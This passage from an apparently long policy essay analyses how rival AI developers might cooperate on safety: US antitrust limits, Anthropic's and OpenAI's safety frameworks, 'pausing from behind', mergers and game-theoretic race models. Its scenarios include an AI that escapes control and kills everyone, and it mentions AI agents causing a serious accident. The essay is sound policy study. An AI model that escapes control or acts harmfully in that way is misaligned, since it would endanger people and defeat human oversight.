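An American company that wants to help a rival also has to consider the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* and later legal commentary suggest roughly this picture:

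| What the companies do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| B publishes a safety tool, or pauses on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| A and B exchange test results, accident reports or known weaknesses | Probably lawful |
| A and B develop safety tests together | Probably lawful, with extra protection if they notify the government |
| A and B exchange prices or planned release dates | Risky, even without a formal agreement |
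| A and B agree to pause research or delay a release | Possibly illegal, whatever the reason |
| A law requires both to pause | Lawful |

The extra protection comes from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Designing a safety test together would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distributing a product, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the act gives only partial protection to companies that agree to slow down.

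A shared auditor is a harder case. If each company promised to pause whenever the auditor found a dangerous ability in anyone's model, one company's failed test would limit the others' output. The companies could argue that a court should apply the rule of reason because the tests are objective and the auditor is independent, but the court might disagree.

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. The old guidelines would have given leading AI companies limited reassurance anyway. They protected research cooperation when at least three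 other independent efforts could take its place, which is hard to meet when only a few companies can build the most advanced AI.

Cybersecurity is a better model. In a 2014 policy statement, the two agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about threats without breaking competition law, and Congress added an explicit exemption in 2015. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that similar guidance could cover weaknesses in AI models, accident reports and defensive methods. Such guidance might not cover talks about how fast to develop AI or when to release it, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

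Companies have already begun to cooperate. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The two positions are compatible because sharing safety information is much easier to defend than agreeing to limit the pace of development.

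Regulators doubt that AI companies need special treatment. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", or making it harder for newcomers to enter the market. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. But Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies to discuss any concrete concerns. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already allows more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

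Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the exemption had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had got an exemption into the bill earlier in the year. The wider question of whether existing law was enough was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put it to contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

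If B gives a valuable tool to A but refuses it to smaller competitors, those competitors may complain that A and B are shutting them out. Anthropic has faced this criticism over Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Mythos Preview to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. The members' exclusive access could violate the Sherman Act, according to a legal analysis cited in *The “Safety” Cartel*. B could reduce the risk by offering its tool to any developer that meets published security standards, and by leaving prices and release plans out of the discussions.

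If A and B are in different countries, export controls may restrict what they can share, and a government may classify the most useful research. But states have sometimes wanted a rival to copy their safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with locks that required a code before the weapons could be used. American officials described the idea publicly in 1962, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it. The locks made an unauthorised launch less likely without making the weapons more destructive, so the United States had little to lose if the Soviet Union copied them.

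## Staying close to the front to gain influence

B can share evidence and tools only if it has something A needs and A is willing to listen. Some developers argue that B can't count on either unless it also builds systems nearly as strong as A's. OpenAI took this view in its 2018 Charter, which calls for it to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". However, OpenAI also promised in the Charter to help a careful rival that gets close to building AGI first.

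### What B would gain from strong models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as constitutional AI, work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Buying access to another company's model is not enough, because interpretability work and training experiments require the model itself.

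This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Anyone can download open-weight models, retrain them and examine their internal calculations, and in 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. A research group can therefore do much of this work without building a leading model. It can't study a danger that exists only in the newest unreleased systems, but neither can a lagging developer until its own systems catch up.

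B also needs strong models to set an example. If B is far behind, it will struggle to hire researchers who want to work on the best systems, and customers who need the most capable model won't care how carefully B tested a weaker one. If B isn't competing with A for the same people and contracts, A loses little by ignoring B's example.

Governments also tend to consult the leading companies. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked several of them to describe their safety policies in nine areas, according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). That gave those companies an early chance to influence what officials thought was reasonable.

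### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its version of this strategy a "race to the top". Amodei describes it as proving by example that a company can act responsibly and relying on "market-like forces" to make its rivals do the same. Rivals can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. Its published risk analyses can also help the public judge the industry. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

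He admits that while a leading company has more influence over the others, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* argues that competition can improve safety but is unlikely to make every developer safe enough. When a model annoys its users, the company has to fix it quickly, and the fix puts pressure on other companies to do the same. That pressure is much weaker for dangers that customers never see, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The developers that matter most for such dangers may also care least about a reputation for safety.

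### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's main evidence for the race to the top is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. This was the first frontier safety framework, a public document explaining which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what protections it will add if it finds them. For example, if a model could help people create biological weapons, Anthropic would have to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies.

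Other companies did follow, but governments were also asking for such policies at the time:

| Date | Framework published | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | The UK asked leading companies for their safety policies that month |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The Bletchley Park summit had taken place the month before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit opened a few days later |
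| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | The Seoul deadline for publishing a framework fell that month |

METR, rather than Anthropic or a government, introduced the idea in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR doesn't build leading models, so outsiders can influence developers with a good proposal, though it took a developer to try this one out.

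The British government then promoted "responsible capability scaling". UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* shows that officials included it in a list of good practices published on 27 October 2023, and noted that several companies were already doing it. The companies published their answers to the government's safety policy enquiries the same day. Anthropic had sent its answers on 5 October, according to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, so its example may have reached its rivals partly through the government.

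OpenAI's framework is the most likely to be a direct imitation of Anthropic's, because it came only three months later and no government had set a deadline. But in late October, days before the summit, OpenAI had announced that it was working on such a policy.

In Seoul in May 2024, the UK Government and South Korea got 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, to commit not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The companies also agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before that summit, 17 months after Anthropic's. This timing suggests that Meta was responding to the deadline more than to a fear of losing staff or customers to a more careful rival.

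Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published frameworks, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower. Nearly a year after the deadline, a public promise to governments had not been enough to make every company publish a framework.

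The timing suggests that government pressure did much to determine when the later companies published. Anthropic had more influence over what they wrote. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

They copied only part of it. All 12 frameworks that METR examined include safeguards for releasing models, but only 9 set conditions for halting a release and only 8 set conditions for halting development. Companies seem to have been more willing to adopt the parts that would let them keep developing and releasing models.

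### How the frameworks have held up

Anthropic (2026) published its own assessment of the policy in February and found that it had pushed staff to build better safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, introduced in May 2025. Some other companies have since added similar filters. California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require developers to publish frameworks, a practice that started as voluntary.

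The policy did much less to create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to be clear warning signs that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

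Anthropic also concluded that it could not take on the most demanding safeguards alone. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky, who led the revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to weaken key commitments if other developers did not match them.

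Anthropic and its rivals therefore influence each other. Under its old policy, Anthropic planned strong future safeguards but could lower them if its rivals did less. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective protection when the cost is similar. Williams and Freund welcome that promise as support for a race to the top, but they worry that companies that copied the original policy may now weaken their own policies too.

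OpenAI has also been rewriting its framework, but for a different reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began after its Astra model approached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and that its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI accepted this large overhead after an accident of its own, whereas a rival's good example had not led to anything comparable.

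The influence of a rival's example is often impossible to separate from the effect of an accident. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the change resembles Anthropic's written constitution for Claude, and that it came after the Hugging Face attack had drawn more attention to the problem. The attack may have prompted OpenAI to make the change, with Anthropic's constitution as a template.

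This gives B a reason to develop safety practices that A can copy with little effort or delay. Rivals have published frameworks and added filters, and doing so hardly slowed them down. B's example has not yet been enough to make A accept a long delay.

### Whether B makes the leader hurry

Staying close also puts pressure on the leader. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic warns that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will be tempted to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It also expects the United States to have more influence over Chinese safety practices if its lead is large. But a close American follower also gives the leader a reason to rush, even if that follower is careful.

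Suppose A leads its nearest rival, C, by six months. A can spend five months on a safety measure and still finish first. If B now builds a system three months behind A's, the same measure would put A two months behind B. B has to do enough good through its research and example to make up for shortening A's lead.

How much harm B does depends on its enmity, if A knows what that is. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.5, halving A's lead from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 60 percent. B would have that effect if it entered the race half as far behind A as C is. But if B's enmity is 0.25 or less, B would rather let A win than take the risk needed to beat it, and A can stay as careful as before. (Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also works if enmity varies.)

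A safety-minded follower could therefore do little harm if it didn't mind coming second. But A would have to believe this, and B's need for revenue would make that harder. B would also take customers from A whether or not B wanted to win.

*Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, posted on LessWrong, said that AI safety might be unsolvable. One reader made a related objection in reply, saying that Anthropic's strategy seemed to be accelerating the race, that even a one-in-three chance of a very pessimistic scenario was high, and that slowing the race should be a top priority. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate.

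### Whether someone else would have filled the place

Defenders of the strategy reply that A would face a close rival even without B. If B were three months behind A and C were three and a half, B's presence would shorten A's lead by only two weeks. Several American companies were within a few months of one another in 2026, so removing one of them would probably have given the leader little extra time.

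Anthropic's early history somewhat supports this reply. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the rush anyway. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the rush by about half a year, assuming Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT.

GPT-4's year-long lead is harder to judge. It was the longest on record, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended it in early 2024. But Google had just released Gemini Ultra, which was roughly as strong as GPT-4, and would probably have overtaken GPT-4 soon anyway.

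The reply is weaker when few developers can reach the front, because B is then harder to replace. It also leaves out where B's people would otherwise have worked. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have had a longer lead to spend on safety, but it might also have reached dangerous capabilities sooner.

### How close is close enough?

How close B has to be to A depends on the kind of influence it wants. Companies well behind the leaders, such as South Korea's Naver, signed the Seoul commitments, so B can take part in an international meeting without a leading model. But it probably has to be within a few months of A to compete with it for recruits and customers.

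Anthropic's record suggests that a developer in second place can still influence the leader. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy while its models were still behind GPT-4, and OpenAI followed with a similar policy within three months. In September 2026, when Anthropic was at or near the front, it promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI made the same promise within hours. However, OpenAI's own agents had recently caused a serious accident, so the faster response doesn't prove that Anthropic's stronger position gave it more influence.

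Research is harder to time. Suppose A's newest model has a flaw that doesn't appear in weaker models. B is three months behind, so the flaw won't appear in its model for three months, and B then needs another two months to find a fix. A would get the fix after five months, but if A pauses to wait for it, B could overtake A after three.

B can't solve this by moving closer. At one month behind, B would have the repair ready after three months but could overtake A after one month. A can safely wait for B's help only if B also stops when it catches up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan. Otherwise B has to find the fault earlier, by studying weaker models or getting access to A's.

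### From follower to leader

Anthropic's early position was close to deliberate following. In March 2023 it said it had started deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In an interview after ChatGPT's release, Amodei said the company should not build models much bigger than other organisations' and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the best. Some early supporters understood this as a promise never to push the frontier, although the public statements did not rule out doing so.

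In *The Checklist*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman described staying close to the frontier as "perhaps our top priority" in the period before AI becomes transformative, subject to safety limits that could be very demanding. He warned that Anthropic would lose most of its chance to contribute if it failed to get enough computing power or missed a major change in method. By November 2026, Amodei was writing about giving up parts of "our commercial lead" for the company's mission.

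This change did not require anyone to abandon the original goal. A developer that must stay close to the front needs more computing power each year, and it has to pay for it by selling models that customers prefer to its rivals'. If it aims a little too low, it loses the money for the next model. A company that fears falling behind more than getting ahead will tend to aim high, and it will take the lead if it aims a little too high.

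It is also hard for a developer to aim for second place. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month gap equals about 3.5 points, but the uncertainty range for a single leading model was about 12 points wide in the summer of 2026. A developer that wanted to stay exactly three months behind could not measure its position precisely enough, and it would not know what its rivals were about to release.

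Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. But it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, according to UA.News, so it now also has public shareholders who bought shares in a leading company. It has still been willing to give up some speed, for example by delaying the training of its next model.

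A developer that wanted to remain a follower could, for example, promise not to release a model that scores higher than its rivals' best public model, as Anthropic roughly did with the first Claude. In 2022, holding back a model mainly meant losing customers. By 2026 an unreleased model could also speed up its owner's research, so the promise would have to limit training and internal use as well. Outside evaluators working inside B could check that B was keeping the promise and tell A, which would give A better evidence that B did not intend to overtake it. B would have to make the promise before it drew level, because keeping it would be much harder once B had customers and shareholders who expected it to lead.

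## Pausing, joining or helping the leader

A follower that promises never to overtake the leader is still in the race. B could go further and stop, or put its researchers and computers to work for A. Either way, B gives up its own chance of winning to make A's victory safer.

### Why a loser might stop

Pausing from behind means that a developer that is behind openly stops racing so that the leader can slow down without losing its lead. The forum post that proposed the idea also called it "losing heroically". In the post's scenario, two developers race to build a superintelligence. The first to finish either gains complete control of the world or loses control of its AI, which kills everyone. The longer the winner pauses before finishing, the smaller the risk of losing control.

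If B can't win, it would rather lose to an A that has taken its time. Once B has stopped, A can win at its own pace, so it would rather win with less risk. The argument works for B if:

- B has almost no chance of winning, however hard it races;
- more time would make A's system safer;
- B would rather see A win safely than see AI take over;
- second place brings no consolation prize, such as a weaker superintelligence that could still protect B.

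A then has a reason to slow down if:

- it can tell that B has stopped;
- it would notice if B started again;
- it could restart in time and still win.

Pausing can be B's better choice even if B still has some chance of winning. Suppose A's system has a 70 percent chance of being safe if B keeps racing and 90 percent if B pauses and A takes more time. B's own system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, and B's enmity is 0.5. A's victory is then worth 0.35 to B in a race and 0.45 after a pause. If B's chance of winning the race is *w*, racing is worth 0.35 + 0.35 × *w* to B, so B should pause if *w* is below about 29 percent. At an enmity of 0.8, the limit falls to 7 percent. Both limits are halved if there is only an even chance that A will use the extra time for safety.

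A may not need much persuading. By the formula in the section on persuasion, A stops to look for a flaw if *p* > *k* × *e*, where *p* is the chance of a flaw and *k* is the chance that a rival overtakes A while it looks. If B was the only rival, B's pause reduces *k* to zero, so even a small chance of a flaw is enough reason for A to stop. The post's author would accept a delay of a few months to bring a risk of 1 or 2 percent close to zero. While looking, A might also discover that the danger is greater than it thought and decide to wait longer.

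But the formula leaves out the profit that A loses by waiting. That profit is one reason the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model always races until it catches up.

A could race harder to make its own position more secure and B's more hopeless. If B then kept going anyway, the race would be more dangerous than before. The author therefore recommended that B pause only if it had already lost and second place was worth nothing.

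In May 2026 the author added a note mostly withdrawing the argument, for two reasons. AI progress might not be smooth enough for the scenario to happen. If abilities can jump suddenly, B can't be sure it has lost, and A can't be sure of restarting in time. The author also no longer thought that a short pause would come close to making a superintelligence safe. If the pause in the example raised A's chance of safety by only 1 percentage point, B should stop only if its chance of winning were below about 1.4 percent.

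These objections don't make the reasoning invalid, but they make its conditions much less likely to hold.

### Proving a pause

The trailing developer can announce that it has stopped, but the leader needs a way to check. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, so the trailing developer could let inspectors confirm that its chips are idle or only serving customers. Research on better methods needs fewer chips and is easier to hide. The trailing developer could also use the pause to prepare a fast restart.

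B could prove its pause most convincingly by selling its chips and letting its researchers leave, since A would know that B could not return quickly. This would also weaken B the most, because B could not respond if A used the extra time to build a more powerful system instead of a safer one. If B kept its chips, it could threaten to restart, but A would have to keep watching it.

B could compromise by promising two months' notice before restarting, with outside inspectors to report any breach. If B is three months behind and A has also paused, A would have five months from the notice before B could catch up, enough time to finish a safety measure that takes five months.

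A third developer makes this harder. Suppose B is three months behind A, and C is four months behind. If B stops, A can spend four months on safety instead of three before it is overtaken. The safety work takes five months, so B has given up the race to gain A one month that isn't enough. For A to finish, every developer close enough to overtake it first has to stop, but each would gain by continuing while the others stopped.

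So many developers were close in capability in 2026 that a pause by one company would have changed little. A law could make every company in one country pause, but it would not bind developers abroad.

### When Anthropic promises to pause

Anthropic's policy is almost the reverse of pausing from behind, because its firmest promise to pause applies when it is ahead. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes the company's promises depend on its competitors:

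| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
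| A competitor that is level or ahead can't make that case | No promise to delay |

Williams and Freund call a model "highly capable" if it could do the work of large, top research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

Anthropic does not define a significant lead. Suppose it is three months ahead and needs five months for safety work. It would start the work, but the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so Anthropic could go ahead before the safety work is finished.

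The argument for pausing from behind is that the developer that is behind should stop so that the leader can become careful. Anthropic does not promise to do this. If it were behind, it would promise to wait only if its rivals were already careful.

Its main reason is that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about slowing down without regulation.

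Some of the most demanding protections may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies could not yet protect a model from the most capable states and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic adds that governments have moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competitiveness.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

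Anthropic's argument is strongest when rivals would ignore its pause. It is weaker if the leader wants to slow down and is hurrying only because Anthropic is close behind. Anthropic's pause could then make the leader safer, as long as no other rival was just as close.

### The critics' reply

Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. The earlier policy did have an escape clause, which in the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

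Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to cross such a threshold without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, unless one of its promises to delay applies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this is a much bigger change than revising a few details. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rules, but thinks it will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

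Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier discussion, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had insisted that it clearly committed the company to pause under certain conditions. Hubinger replied that he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

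Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have believed there was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, or of people making important decisions because of such promises.

Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he considered unworkable, and did not want the company to pause just to keep its word. But he wanted people to hold it accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still regret the change because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. A published report of high risk would have less effect if Anthropic released the model anyway.

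In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought it appropriate, even if its safety policy did not require it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause, so the statement gives a rival little assurance that Anthropic will.

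If a developer that is behind wants the leader to respond to its pause, it can't reserve the right to change its promise whenever the race gets harder. A contract, a law or an outside inspector would make the promise more believable.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

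Helping the leader could work where pausing alone would not. In the earlier example, A needs five months for safety work and C is four months behind. If B only stops, C still overtakes A. But if B's researchers and computers also help A finish the work in three months, A stays a month ahead of C. A would have to use the help for safety, because the same researchers and computers could also speed up the race.

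The promise is difficult to apply because OpenAI left its main terms undefined:

- It did not explain whose values a "value-aligned" project should share, or how careful a "safety-conscious" one had to be.
- It gave no method for estimating a rival's chance of success. Two companies could both appear to have a better-than-even chance within two years, in which case each might expect the other to step aside.
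- Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over its computers.
- OpenAI named no outside judge, so a company that wanted to keep racing could decide that its rival was not careful enough.

There is no public record of OpenAI ever acting on the promise.

*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project. Instead, OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. It also pledges to be open about changes to its principles, and notes that it has become a much larger force in the world.

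The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the promise may formally still apply. But OpenAI left the promise out of its newer principles, and a rival would be unwise to count on it.

### Mergers, shares and information

A and B could instead negotiate a deal in which each gives something up:

| Deal | What B offers | What A offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Its safety findings, accident reports and evidence of its progress | The same, with early warning of dangerous abilities | Each can keep back the most useful facts |
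| Shared equity | To stop competing | A share of A's profits, possibly with voting rights | A might refuse to pay after it wins |
| Merger | Its staff, chips and research | Part-ownership and a say in decisions | It leaves one fewer independent developer |

Exchanging information requires the least trust, but it also does the least to change either side's desire to win. It could prevent a race caused by each side overestimating the other. If future AI chips can report how their owners use them, A and B could give each other access to those reports.

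Equity changes B's incentives directly. Suppose B is behind but has a 40 percent chance of winning if it keeps racing. With the figures from the start of this section and an enmity of 0.5 on both sides, racing is worth 0.49 to B and 0.56 to A. Stopping without getting anything in return would be worth only 0.45 to B, so B keeps racing.

Now A offers B a stake worth 0.2 if A wins safely. The stake cuts B's enmity to 0.3, so stopping is now worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to B. A gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so both do better than they would by racing. This assumes B trusts A to hand over the stake and A trusts B to stop.

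A court can enforce such a contract between companies as long as both have to obey the court. If A gained a decisive strategic advantage, it might no longer have to obey. Two rival states would have no court to enforce the deal. Money might also matter little to a state that feared losing its independence.

A merger puts B's people inside A's project. The two teams can then share results freely and work on safety without competing with each other, and B's people can object if A's managers ignore a danger. A has to give B's owners enough shares and influence to make the merger attractive. If the merged company is also well ahead of C, it can spend more time on safety than either A or B could alone.

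OpenAI and Anthropic briefly considered something like this. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified that the two companies discussed a merger in the following days, with Anthropic's leaders taking over. He opposed the idea. The talks failed, and Altman returned within a week. Anthropic was the lagging developer at the time, so the deal would have put B's leaders in charge of A's models.

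A government could also impose a merger, as it does on the trailing American companies in one ending of *AI 2027*. The merger would then not need B's consent, but B would lose its chance to bargain over how the winner uses its power.

### When a leader will pay its rival to stop

If no court can enforce a deal, each side will keep it only if doing so is in its own interest. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines a deal in which the leading state shares some of its technology and the lagging state gives up trying to build transformative AI.

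In their model, both states start with some knowledge of AI, and A has more. In each period a state decides whether to pay for research. Research sometimes leads to a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery by the more advanced state might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

Under the deal, only A does research. Each time A makes a discovery, it gives B one piece of its older technology, so the gap between them stays the same. But A keeps transformative AI for itself. If A stops sharing or B starts researching, the deal ends for good and the states may start to race.

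A is guaranteed to win, and B gets a growing supply of technology without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents, because B does no research of its own and uses only technology that A has already tested.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a piece of technology is worth 0.9 per period to A if only A has it, and 0.45 to each state if both do. A can therefore gain 0.45 per period, for as long as it stays ahead, by keeping one discovery to itself. But B would then start researching, and its accidents would cost A an average of 0.25 per period until the race ended. B might also win, which would leave A worse off by 5 in every later period. Whether A keeps the deal depends on how far behind B is:

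| B's distance behind A | What happens |
|---|---|
| One discovery | B refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking A |
| Two discoveries | Both keep the deal |
| Three discoveries or more | A breaks the deal because B is unlikely to win |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In this example, a state makes a discovery in 40 percent of the periods it spends on research, so a gap of two discoveries equals about five periods of research.

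The effect appears when ordinary AI technology is valuable enough that B would do research even with no hope of winning. If the technology is worth less, a large enough gap prevents a race, because B either accepts a deal or gives up even without one. No gap prevents a race if the technology is worth too much. A may also keep sharing with a B that is too far behind to win if B's accidents would be harmful enough.

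Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If losing the race would be very bad for A, it will share technology with B even if B is further behind, because a small chance of defeat is enough to worry A.

A could not achieve the same result with money. If A paid B in instalments to stop its research, B would fall further behind until A had no reason to keep paying. B would foresee this and refuse. If A paid everything at once, B could take the money and keep racing. Giving B technology works better because it keeps B close enough to return to the race if A breaks its promise.

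A developer that is behind and has no hope of winning may still do best by pausing, but it shouldn't expect the leader to give it anything in return. To get something, it would have to negotiate while it is still a threat. It would also have to keep the ability to restart, although the leader would find a pause easier to believe if the developer gave that up.

Stafford and Trager find that a deal between the two states can survive even if neither can fully check on the other. A little cheating by B might even help, because it makes the deal more attractive to B without threatening A's victory. Large-scale cheating would probably require B to hire people and buy equipment that A would notice.

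Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear energy in return. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian aid helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them, though alliances also mattered. Critics object that the aid sometimes helped spread weapons technology.

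That objection is more serious for AI. Inspectors can usually tell a power station from a bomb factory, but a model that writes software for hospitals can also write software for AI research. Anything valuable that A could offer B might also help B catch up.

The model also leaves out how much A spends on safety. A deal would remove the pressure on A to hurry, but A might still build an unsafe system because it underestimated the danger. B would need to make A's safety work a condition of the deal.

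### The danger of helping one winner

All these arrangements would make it more likely that a single developer ends up with power that nobody can check. Even if B helped avoid a disaster with A's AI, A could still become a dictator. After a pause or merger, there might also be no second project able to defend against the winner's AI or notice a flaw in its methods.

The forum post on pausing from behind answers that in a truly desperate race, one developer is about to control everything anyway, so B adds little to the danger by stopping. That reply depends on B being right that it has already lost. If several developers would otherwise share the benefits of AI, B's withdrawal could create the concentration of power it had thought inevitable.

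OpenAI's position has shifted between two conflicting worries, a reckless race and one developer controlling AGI. In 2018 it was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, and it offered to help a careful rival finish first. By 2026, according to Desmarais, Altman was comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and arguing that the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. A company that takes this view has much less reason to help one rival win, however careful that rival is.

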